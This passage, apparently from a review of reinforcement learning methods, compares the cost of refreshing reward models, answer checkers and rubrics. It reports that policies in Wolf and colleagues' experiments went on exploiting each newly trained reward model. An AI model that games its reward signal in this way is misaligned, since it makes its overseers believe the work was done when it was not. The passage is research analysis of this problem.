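Preference labels are often the main expense. In Wolf and colleagues' procedure, one round needs 1,000 labels and four rounds need 4,000. Their three ways of choosing the data all need the same number of new labels, so joining the datasets adds only computation. With joined datasets, the reward models train on 10,000 comparisons over four rounds, counting repeats, instead of 4,000. Each run of the whole procedure took about 35 hours on one A100 processor, with models far smaller than those in commercial chatbots.

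If a program checks the answers, nobody has to label them, but the model still has to generate them. Kim and colleagues used 3.32 billion tokens to find the problems that their model nearly always solved and 1.94 billion to choose where to cut the wrong answers. They estimate that sampling more selectively would reduce these figures to 0.64 billion and 0.11 billion. Most of this work has to be repeated at each refresh, and refreshing gained only half a point in their experiment.

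Rubrics can take less computation to update. *EvoRubrics* (2026) lists 40 calls to the judge model for every 32 answers in a method that revises its rubrics during training. This is one call per answer, plus one extra call for each of the eight questions.

Each new scorer also has its own errors. In Wolf and colleagues' fourth round, the reward model had been trained on answers from policies that exploited earlier reward models, yet the new policy still exploited it. Refreshing the scorer more often would leave less time to exploit each version, but it would also mean collecting labels more often or using fewer for each update.

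New labels are worth these drawbacks only if they add information that the model can't distort. Repeating the majority vote doesn't add such information, as the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments showed.
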